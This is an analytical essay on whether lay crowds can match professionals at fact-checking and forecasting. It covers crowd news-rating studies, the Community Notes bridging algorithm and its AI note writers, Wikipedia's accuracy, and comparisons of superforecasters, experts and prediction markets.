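Deciding whether a news story is true is a classification task, like naming the animal in a photograph. Judging news is probably harder for a crowd, because the people behind false stories want readers to believe them, and readers may have political reasons to prefer one answer. Social media companies would still like crowds to do it. When Facebook had roughly two billion daily users, the world had only a few hundred fact-checking organisations, according to *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021).

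### Rating the news

The best-known favourable evidence comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which compared 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk with three professional fact-checkers on 207 articles. Facebook's software had flagged the articles because they looked likely to be misleading, were spreading widely, or dealt with health or civic affairs. Each layperson rated 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. They saw only the headline and the first sentence or so, though half of them also saw the publisher's web address. The fact-checkers read the whole article and researched its main claim.

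Everyone rated each article on seven scales, such as how accurate and how unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. The three fact-checkers often disagreed. Their averages correlated with each other at 0.62, and when they had to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "not sure", all three gave the same answer for only 49 per cent of the articles.

The researchers then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. For crowds of eight who saw the publisher, the average rating correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. For crowds of 12 who didn't see the publisher, the correlation was 0.57. Neither correlation differs significantly from 0.62, and the claim that 8 to 12 laypeople match a fact-checker is based on that result. But the confidence interval for the crowd of eight runs from 0.51 to 0.65, so a crowd that size could also be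 noticeably worse than a fact-checker. For crowds of 22 who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly higher than 0.62.

However, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that this comparison favours the crowd. The crowd had to predict the average of three fact-checkers, while each fact-checker had to predict a single colleague. An average is easier to predict, because some of the fact-checkers' individual quirks cancel out. If the fact-checkers' ratings are equally spread and correlate with each other at $r$, and the crowd correlates with a single fact-checker at $c$, its correlation with the average of three is

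$$c\sqrt{\frac{3}{1+2r}}.$$

With $r = 0.62$, the square root is about 1.16, so the crowd's correlation of 0.66 is equivalent to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is below 0.62. Allen and colleagues made the like-for-like comparison in an appendix, and Resnick and colleagues report that about fifty laypeople did slightly worse in that comparison than one fact-checker. The crowd came close to a fact-checker, which is impressive for people who hadn't read the articles.

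Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd's ratings could separate the articles that fact-checkers mostly called true from the rest. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true article gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen untrue one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a crowd rates three true articles 6, 5 and 3, and two untrue articles 4 and 2. The true article has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The crowd of 26 had an AUC of 0.86 when it saw the publisher and 0.83 when it didn't.

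An AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff between true and untrue, but a platform that labels stories has to choose one. With the best cutoff, the crowd of 26 agreed with the fact-checkers' verdict on about 83 per cent of articles when all three fact-checkers agreed with each other, and on about 74 per cent when they did not. The AUC was also lower for the disputed articles, at between 0.74 and 0.78 compared with above 0.9 for the others. Some of the crowd's apparent errors on the disputed articles may have been the fact-checkers' errors, since the fact-checkers' majority opinion counted as the correct answer.

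Laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on political and other articles. But the fact-checkers agreed with each other less on political ones (0.56 against 0.69), so the crowd compared better with them on politics without being more accurate.

### A less favourable result

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that crowds did worse than professionals. The researchers collected 12,883 judgements from ordinary people on 135 popular stories from websites known for publishing false news, all within 72 hours of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same stories in the same period, and the researchers treated their most common answer as the truth.

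A single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8 per cent of the time. A crowd's most common answer agreed with the fact-checkers less than 63 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent when the crowd included only people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68 per cent, just below the fact-checkers' 69.4 per cent on the articles used for that test.

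*A Modest Ox* describes three differences from the earlier experiment that might explain this. Its stories all came from low-quality sources, whereas Facebook's list included mainstream ones. Its participants judged new stories, while many of the stories in the earlier experiment were months or years old. They also received the full article instead of just the headline and opening.

Resnick and colleagues had a new set of people rate articles from both experiments, which allows a partial test of these explanations. Under each of three conditions, 54 Mechanical Turk workers, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, judged each of 368 articles. Four experienced journalists also rated the articles. The researchers scored both crowds and journalists by how well their ratings predicted those of one journalist left out of the group.

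When the laypeople only looked at the article, about eight of them matched one journalist, but even 54 couldn't match two. When each person first had to search for evidence, between three and four matched one journalist and about 15 matched three. The results were similar for both collections of articles, including the low-quality stories from the Godel experiment, so the choice of stories is unlikely to explain most of the conflict. Laypeople were worse at predicting the journalists on those stories, but so were other journalists. Seeing the full article is also an unlikely explanation, since the people in this study saw it and did well.

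Timing is harder to dismiss, because the laypeople in Resnick's study rated the stories weeks or months after publication, when a search could find a correction or professional fact-check that did not exist in the first three days. Chance may also have contributed. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with only 135 stories, a score of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so even if a crowd and a journalist were equally good, one could easily score 62 per cent and the other 69.

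Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review this research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and conclude that crowds can identify misinformation. Three of the four reviewers also co-wrote the favourable 2021 study. Their conclusion seems right for older stories, but the evidence is much weaker for breaking news, which platforms would most like to have checked.

Resnick's third condition shows how shared sources can limit a crowd. Participants reviewed links that earlier participants had found instead of searching for themselves. They agreed with one another more than the people who searched alone, and liberals and conservatives were closer together. Yet in groups of five or more, their average predicted the journalists' judgments less well. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led to correlated errors.

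The benefit of searching may be somewhat exaggerated. Only 28 per cent of the people assigned to search passed the entry test, compared with 41 per cent of those who just read, so the searchers who passed may already have been more diligent. Facebook also paid for the study. Searching costs more, too. The researchers paid $1 per rating with research and 50 cents without, whereas Allen and colleagues paid about 90 cents in total for ten quick ratings of a headline.

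### How Community Notes works

Professional fact-checkers also have to explain what is wrong with a claim and where the evidence is. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, asks volunteers to do this on the social network X. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), any user who meets certain activity thresholds can become a contributor.

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note and cites a source. At first only other contributors see the note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. If the note scores high enough, X shows it to everyone under the post.

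Until 28 February 2022, a simple majority decided, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Under that rule, whichever political side supplies more raters can publish notes that the other side thinks are wrong. X replaced it with a "bridging" model, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. The model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

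$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), $\mu$ is how favourable ratings are overall, $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The product of $f_u$ and $f_n$ is positive when viewpoint and slant match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

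The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. In practice, the viewpoint scale closely follows political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning ones above it.

Suppose 90 left-leaning raters with $f_u = -1$ all call a note helpful, and 10 right-leaning raters with $f_u = 1$ all call it unhelpful. If $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone and we ignore the penalty, $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = -0.5$ fit these ratings exactly. The predicted rating is $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1$ for left-leaning raters and $0.3 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0$ for right-leaning raters. The note's helpfulness score, $i_n$, is only 0.2, even though 90 per cent of raters called it helpful. A second note that both sides rate at 0.8 on average scores 0.5,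 because $f_n$ is 0 when the two sides' average ratings are the same.

To appear in public, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several other checks, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. He shows that the penalty acts as though every note started with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If raters like a note 0.6 more than the other terms predict, its score after $k$ ratings is roughly

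$$0.6 \times \frac{k}{k + 9}.$$

That is about 0.32 after ten ratings, and it takes 18 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty keeps a few enthusiasts from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. X has since added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

None of these terms measures truth. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note is right if people's mistakes come mainly from their politics, but the model can't detect misconceptions that both sides share, such as those about the size of minority groups. The model also has only one viewpoint scale. In its March 2026 opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, warns that this could fail in countries divided along several lines at once, such as religion, language and caste. Majority groups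 might then agree on a misleading note about a minority.

### Are the notes accurate, and do they arrive in time?

The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate. For a study in *JAMA*, medical professionals checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 98 per cent of them accurate, according to Laprevotte, or 97 per cent, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and the study didn't include notes by professional fact-checkers on the same posts. In another study that Laprevotte cites, notes agreed with fact-checkers' verdicts far more often than they disagreed.

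The bigger problem is that X publishes few notes. Of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11 per cent. Earlier research found that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any. Many of the unpublished notes may be good. Laprevotte examined unpublished notes that met every requirement of the main model except the helpfulness score. About a third had ratings that were favourable enough, but too few ratings.

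He also tested a rule that would publish a note if its ratings were at least as strong, in several respects, as those of notes X had already published. It would have added nearly 36,000 notes. Randomly selected raters gave these notes favourable ratings 85.8 per cent of the time, against 86.5 per cent for notes that X had published but the new rule would not have. This suggests that X could publish many more notes without making them less helpful, but he did not check whether the notes were true. The rule would also make it easier for a few accounts working together to get a note published.

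Notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, and older studies found that roughly 80 per cent of a post's engagement had already happened by then. One study found that reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note was attached, but another found that introducing the system had only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation. Professional fact-checkers are not necessarily faster. During the 2022 US midterm elections, their median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. (These delays aren't strictly comparable, because one starts with a single post and the other with the first appearance of a story.)

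Contributors also rely on professionals. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by Borenstein and others that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. They also cite a comparison by Zhao and Naaman, in which volunteers were faster than fact-checkers but tended to build on professional work when a topic was common. An accurate note may therefore rely partly on a fact-checker's work, so accurate notes are weak evidence that volunteers could manage without fact-checkers. If a platform stopped paying for professional fact-checks, its volunteers would probably have fewer good sources to cite.

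### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, but people still do all the rating. By September 2026, the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, SpaceXAI.

A new AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes, for example that the links work and that each note addresses the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, the number of notes it can write each day depends on how people rate its notes. The AI writer receives lists of posts on which users have requested a note or asked a chatbot whether something is true.

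The Community Writer, an AI system built by SpaceXAI, wrote 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that X showed. It first predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of the company's Grok model then search for evidence and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. If early ratings are poor, the system deletes the note so that volunteers don't waste time on it. Among posts with a published note, 42 per cent had notes proposed only by AI and 30 per cent had notes proposed only by people.

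Raters seem to like AI notes more than human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger political views, especially on the right. Fewer of the AI notes were published (13 per cent, against 18 per cent of the human notes), but the AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings.

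Li and Bakker measured helpfulness, and raters may reward a neutral tone and a respectable link even when a note is wrong. The Community Writer has the same weakness because its developers trained parts of it to predict what raters would find helpful. It also writes so many notes that a blind spot in Grok could affect half of those that X shows. Human raters would then have to catch errors in notes that sound confident and cite sources.

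### Meta's version

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced in January 2025 that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. Contributors rate notes as helpful or not, and Meta publishes those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. By September 2026 the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 published notes, and more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Mündges calculates that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor.

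These figures don't measure how many false posts the system misses. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered just 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The comparison is one-sided, since volunteers may have written about many posts that the website ignored, but it suggests that notes are not replacing the professionals' work. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published after the November midterm elections, reports that volunteers corrected politicians but that some of their notes were not really fact-checks.

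Meta is now testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public can't see the notes there yet, and professional fact-checking continues during the test (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). The Oversight Board has urged Meta to keep the professionals alongside the volunteers (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*). In its March opinion, the board had already expressed serious doubts about the delays and the small number of published notes, but it couldn't assess how well the system worked in the US. Meta had given it only summary figures, in confidence.

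### Wikipedia and Britannica

Wikipedia is a much older test of whether volunteers can write up facts. Its editors see and change one another's work, so they are more like the discussion groups that agreed on the height of the Eiffel Tower than the crowd at the Plymouth ox-weighing competition, who answered separately. Nobody knows how many of the editors are experts on what they write about, which was also a problem with the Plymouth crowd.

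In 2005, the journal *Nature* compared Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica in a news report by Jim Giles, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. It sent specialists pairs of articles on scientific subjects without telling them which encyclopaedia each came from, and got back 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article.

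Britannica published a long rebuttal in 2006, *Fatally Flawed*, and asked for a retraction. It argued that many of the supposed errors were not errors, that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' claims, and that some reviewers had received only extracts, or text from other Britannica publications such as its yearbook. It also pointed out that even by *Nature*'s count, Wikipedia had about a third more inaccuracies.

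*Nature* refused to retract the report. It replied that the reviewers did not know which encyclopaedia each text came from and that it had treated both the same way, so reviewers' mistakes should not have favoured either. This answers the complaint about unchecked claims well, but it is less convincing about the extracts. Cutting a long article creates more apparent omissions than cutting a short one, so the same treatment could have hurt one encyclopaedia more. Wikipedia's science articles were probably somewhat less accurate than Britannica's, but much closer in accuracy than most people would have expected from volunteers.

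*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring and colleagues, 2014) compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. The information was 99.7 per cent accurate, but the articles contained only 83.8 per cent of what was in the textbooks. Because the textbooks were the standard for comparison, Wikipedia could at best have matched them. The omissions matter more to a student or a patient, who can't easily tell that a side effect is missing.

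## Do crowds forecast events better than specialists?

Forecasting is a fairer test of crowds than fact-checking, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. It has also produced the boldest claim in favour of crowds, that amateurs using Google did 30 per cent better than American intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent?

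The claim grew out of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started in the early 2010s. Research teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probabilities of geopolitical events. The best-known team was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The intelligence services also had a prediction market for their own analysts. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius published a leaked comparison of the two.

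In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Leech and Yagudin traced the figure to an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues. They describe the study again in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an essay for the American think tank IFP, and put the headline gap at 35 per cent. The gap is real, but it comes from comparing two groups whose forecasts Goldstein and colleagues combined in very different ways.

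The analysts' forecasts came from market prices. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. One can read a price of 70 cents as a 70 per cent chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is 90 per cent can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. But this requires enough traders to notice and correct a wrong price. The analysts' market apparently had little trading, and a classified market can't let in outsiders to provide more.

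The amateurs' forecasts came from the most accurate of about twenty formulas. This formula combined recent forecasts from thousands of volunteers, giving more weight to some volunteers, such as those with better records. It then "extremised" the result by moving it closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

Extremising can help because people often know different things. If several people each have a different clue that an event will happen, each might put the chance at 70 per cent, but someone who had all the clues would be more confident. Suppose a crowd's average forecast is 70 per cent on a set of questions, and 85 per cent of those events happen. The crowd's Brier score is $0.85 \times 0.3^2 + 0.15 \times 0.7^2 = 0.15$. Moving every forecast from 70 to 85 per cent lowers the score to about 0.128, an improvement of 15 per cent with the same people and the same information. So a formula like this could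 account for much of a 30 per cent gap.

Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best formula for the amateurs' forecasts after seeing the results, which favours the amateurs. This probably made little difference, because they report that several other formulas were less than 2 per cent apart in accuracy.

The amateurs' own prediction market performed about as well as the analysts' market. According to IFP, a like-for-like comparison gave the amateurs an advantage of about 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. So the amateurs did better than the analysts, roughly as well or worse, depending on how the researchers combined the amateurs' forecasts. To find out which group was better at forecasting, researchers would also need individual probabilities from the analysts, so that they could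 combine both groups' forecasts with the same formula.

The winning forecasts came from a mixed crowd, though many people also believe that they came from superforecasters alone. Superforecasters were the generalists whom the Good Judgment Project selected each year from the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers. Mellers and colleagues credited them with the win in a 2017 paper, and Leech and Yagudin at first repeated the claim in their review. A reader, Tim Oliver, objected that the winning formula used thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. In March 2022 a representative of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. Leech and Yagudin corrected their review and said they knew of no research that compared superforecasters with the analysts' market. Superforecasters might well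 have beaten the analysts by more than the mixed crowd did, but this study didn't test them separately.

It is also doubtful that the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. Another reader, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, pointed out that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament covered many subjects. A specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions, so they may have kept to their own fields or treated the market as a break from work. Much of the information that would settle this is classified.

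### How good is the rest of the evidence?

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that specialists predicted political events in their own regions little better than chance and no better than "dilettantes". This is good evidence that political experts are often poor forecasters. It is weaker evidence for lay crowds, because the dilettantes were mostly experts forecasting outside their own fields, and the undergraduates Tetlock also tested did worse than both groups. Leech and Yagudin leave the book out of their main comparison because Tetlock tested no skilled amateur forecasters.

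Their review found surprisingly few studies that compared practised forecasters with experts. They are 99 per cent confident that these forecasters beat the general public and 95 per cent confident that they beat simple statistical models, but much less sure that they beat experts. In several studies, the experts had goals other than accuracy, or there were too few of them to produce a good average. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3 per cent better.

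Intelligence analysts are particularly hard to score because their reports seldom give probabilities. Researchers in one study in the review asked readers to estimate the probability each report implied. The psychologist David Mandel later pointed out that the readers who were the best forecasters themselves also produced the best scores for the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. The reports' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader. A comparison based on such scores may measure the readers' skill as much as the analysts'.

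Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment Inc, objected that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, so they can't show how superforecasters compare with experts. He also argued for combining the two groups instead of choosing between them. He is right about the studies, but the same gap leaves very little evidence that superforecasters are better than experts. Another reader thought the review was out of date because commercial prediction markets had improved so much. Yagudin replied that he had seen no innovation that changed the picture, and quoted Mellers and Tetlock's remark that it had "proved stubbornly hard to improve prediction markets".

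By 2023, Leech and Yagudin suspected that the best forecasters had an advantage of 10 per cent or more over experts without training in probabilities. That seems a little high, since the like-for-like difference in Goldstein's study could have been chance and the disease study found 3 per cent. Their IFP essay also includes a case in which the specialists clearly did better. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of the forecasting website Metaculus did not put the chance above 50 per cent until mid-February 2022. The US warnings were public, so the forecasters could have followed them, but many people at the time had good reasons to distrust claims based on secret evidence.

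### Superforecasters, experts and the public on the same questions

A better comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers.

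Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

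The results therefore don't support the idea that anybody can forecast as well as an expert. Superforecasters are laypeople on most subjects they forecast, but they have a lot of practice and a record of success, so in this report's terms they are practised amateurs. However, the comparison with the public is between individuals, and averaging the public's answers might have closed some of the gap.

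Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the largest difference between the groups. Someone with access to ten experts and ten superforecasters would therefore gain much more from pooling their forecasts than from working out which group to trust.

But individual participants did worse than two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The participants' median forecast probably did slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. A rule that ignores the news does well in quiet years, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do when something important changes.

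AI advanced quickly, and both groups underestimated its progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved. The first three results are from benchmarks that test models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
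| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast this event more accurately than the superforecasters, but still poorly. They gave it an 8.6 per cent chance and it happened, so their squared error was about 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

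The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both climate technology and AI. This made them more accurate about climate technology, where progress was slow, and less accurate about AI, where it was fast. The two groups tied overall, but a different mix of questions might have put either one ahead. The questions within a field are also not independent. All four AI results depended on how fast language models and related systems improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The tie is therefore less certain than it would be with 38 unrelated questions.

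The Forecasting Research Institute found that these scores did not help in deciding whose views about the distant future to trust. The correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Predicting experiments and social trends

Researchers can check forecasts sooner if they ask people to predict the results of an experiment. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had thousands of online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different conditions, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. They then asked 208 academic experts, along with students and other online workers, to predict how much people would press the keys in each of 15 conditions.

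The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. As a group, the experts were also more accurate than the non-experts, but no better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. This could happen if the non-experts shared a bias. If they guessed 200 presses too low for every condition, for example, their forecasts would all be wrong but their ranking would be perfect. So a company may not need experts to find out which of several incentives works best, but it probably does need them to budget for the output.

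Academic rank, citations and field did not predict accuracy among the experts. This may be because academics earn rank and citations for explaining behaviour rather than for predicting the size of an effect in a particular experiment.

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, found even less benefit from expertise. Teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts of trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models or the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a lay crowd and specialists on future events. However, it compares the public's pooled forecasts with those of the typical team, not with the average of all the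 teams' forecasts. Scientists with expertise in the particular trend did better than those without it, as did those who used simpler models.

Slow trends make it hard for specialists to show their expertise, for the same reason that they made simple rules look good in the risk tournament. If the best forecast of next month's life satisfaction is close to this month's level, a specialist has little to add and might make the forecast worse by adjusting it.

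### COVID-19

IFP reports that Metaculus users predicted US cases and deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic better than a panel of experts did. It also says that an anonymous Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings, while many public health experts were playing down the risk. That warning is weak evidence that crowds forecast better, since a website with many users will usually have somebody who was right early, and readers would have needed to know which user to believe.

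In a larger project, the forecasting company Hypermind tracked how experts and experienced forecasters did on 217 questions about infectious diseases. This seems to be the source of Leech and Yagudin's 3 per cent difference in favour of the forecasters. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had chosen to join a forecasting project, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, which would make the forecasters' advantage look too small.

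Laypeople without forecasting experience did worse than experts. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 other British adults in April 2020. Everyone made four predictions about the pandemic up to the end of the year, including the number of deaths in the UK, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the right answer.

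If people had been well calibrated, about three of their four ranges would have contained the truth. An average of 1.8 of the experts' four ranges did, but only about 12 per cent of the laypeople's. The experts' predictions were also more accurate than the laypeople's, including those of the laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

These comparisons are between individuals, so they don't rule out that a lay crowd would have done better. On UK deaths, at least, pooling the forecasts would still have produced a large underestimate. The median forecast was about 25,000 deaths among some two thousand laypeople and about 30,000 among 140 experts, while the actual number was about 75,000. Nearly all of the error in both medians was shared bias.

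The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested very different crowds. Metaculus users and Hypermind's forecasters choose to forecast, update their answers and see their scores. The laypeople in Recchia's study answered once, a few weeks into the first lockdown, on a subject most had never thought about. The comparisons suggest that forecasting experience can substitute for some medical knowledge, but not that members of the public with neither can forecast well.

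### A million forecasts

The largest study of collective forecasts appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms. People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi and mostly play money on Manifold, while on Metaculus they give probabilities without trading. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 subjects, and were made hours to years ahead.

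The platforms' forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a p per cent chance happened about p per cent of the time (Tabarrok, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, 2026). According to a Russian-language summary, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the relevant information did not exist yet. The forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

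A platform's forecasts can be well calibrated on average because errors in different subjects cancel out. Suppose a platform gives a 30 per cent chance to each of 100 events about wars and 100 about elections. If 20 of the war events and 40 of the election events happen, the overall rate is 60 out of 200, or exactly 30 per cent. The platform looks perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts were too high for wars and too low for elections.

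Dickerson and colleagues found that the platforms made errors of this kind. They overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. The overestimates may arise because people write questions about wars and inventions when these are in the news, and most of the dramatic things people worry about don't happen. A market price on whether a war will start is probably a little too high.

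The underestimates for elections are harder to interpret. In a race between two candidates, if one candidate's price is too low, the other's should be too high, so the errors should average about zero. The bias must come partly from which contracts the platforms list, or from how the researchers counted them. It doesn't mean that raising every candidate's chances would improve an election forecast.

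Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 292 million trades on 327,000 contracts and found that a price of 70 cents can correspond to different probabilities. On Kalshi, four factors explained 87.3 per cent of the variation in calibration: how far away the event was, the subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades. A single correction for a whole subject is therefore too crude, because political prices may be biased differently a year before an event than a day before it.

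The preprint of the Tel Aviv study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious. It notes the biases "in highly consequential areas" and says the results don't provide certainty about single events. The caution seems right, especially since calibration measures only part of what people want from a forecast.

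### Why calibration doesn't show that crowds beat experts

The Tel Aviv study had no separate group of experts, so it can't show that the platforms would beat one. Calibration, its main measure, couldn't show this even with an expert group, because someone who gives the base rate every time is also perfectly calibrated. Decker (2026) makes this objection to the study in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*

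The Brier score takes this into account. If a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities, so that $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts say $p_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of those events happen, the score splits into three parts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is the base rate. The first part is the calibration error. The second part, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. It has a minus sign because more resolution means a better score. The third part depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

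Suppose a crowd and an expert forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. The crowd gives 60 per cent to half of them and 40 per cent to the rest, and is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the first 50 happen and 20 of the other 50. Its Brier score is $0 - 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.24$, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50 per cent every time. The expert is overconfident, giving 95 per cent to one half and 5 per cent to the other when those events happen 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The expert's score is $0.0025 - 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.0925$, which is much more accurate than the crowd's despite the worse calibration.

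Testing whether markets beat other forecasters therefore requires comparing their scores on the same events. Decker did this for several subjects and found that markets consistently beat every benchmark except, in sports, other betting markets. On geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, a system at Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in combat. This is better evidence than calibration, but ViEWS is a statistical model, and a panel of specialists on the countries concerned might beat it.

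Decker also found no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate, which casts some doubt on thin trading as the explanation for the analysts' poor results in the IARPA tournament. However, Decker studied public markets, most of which probably have much more trading than a classified market with only a few active traders.

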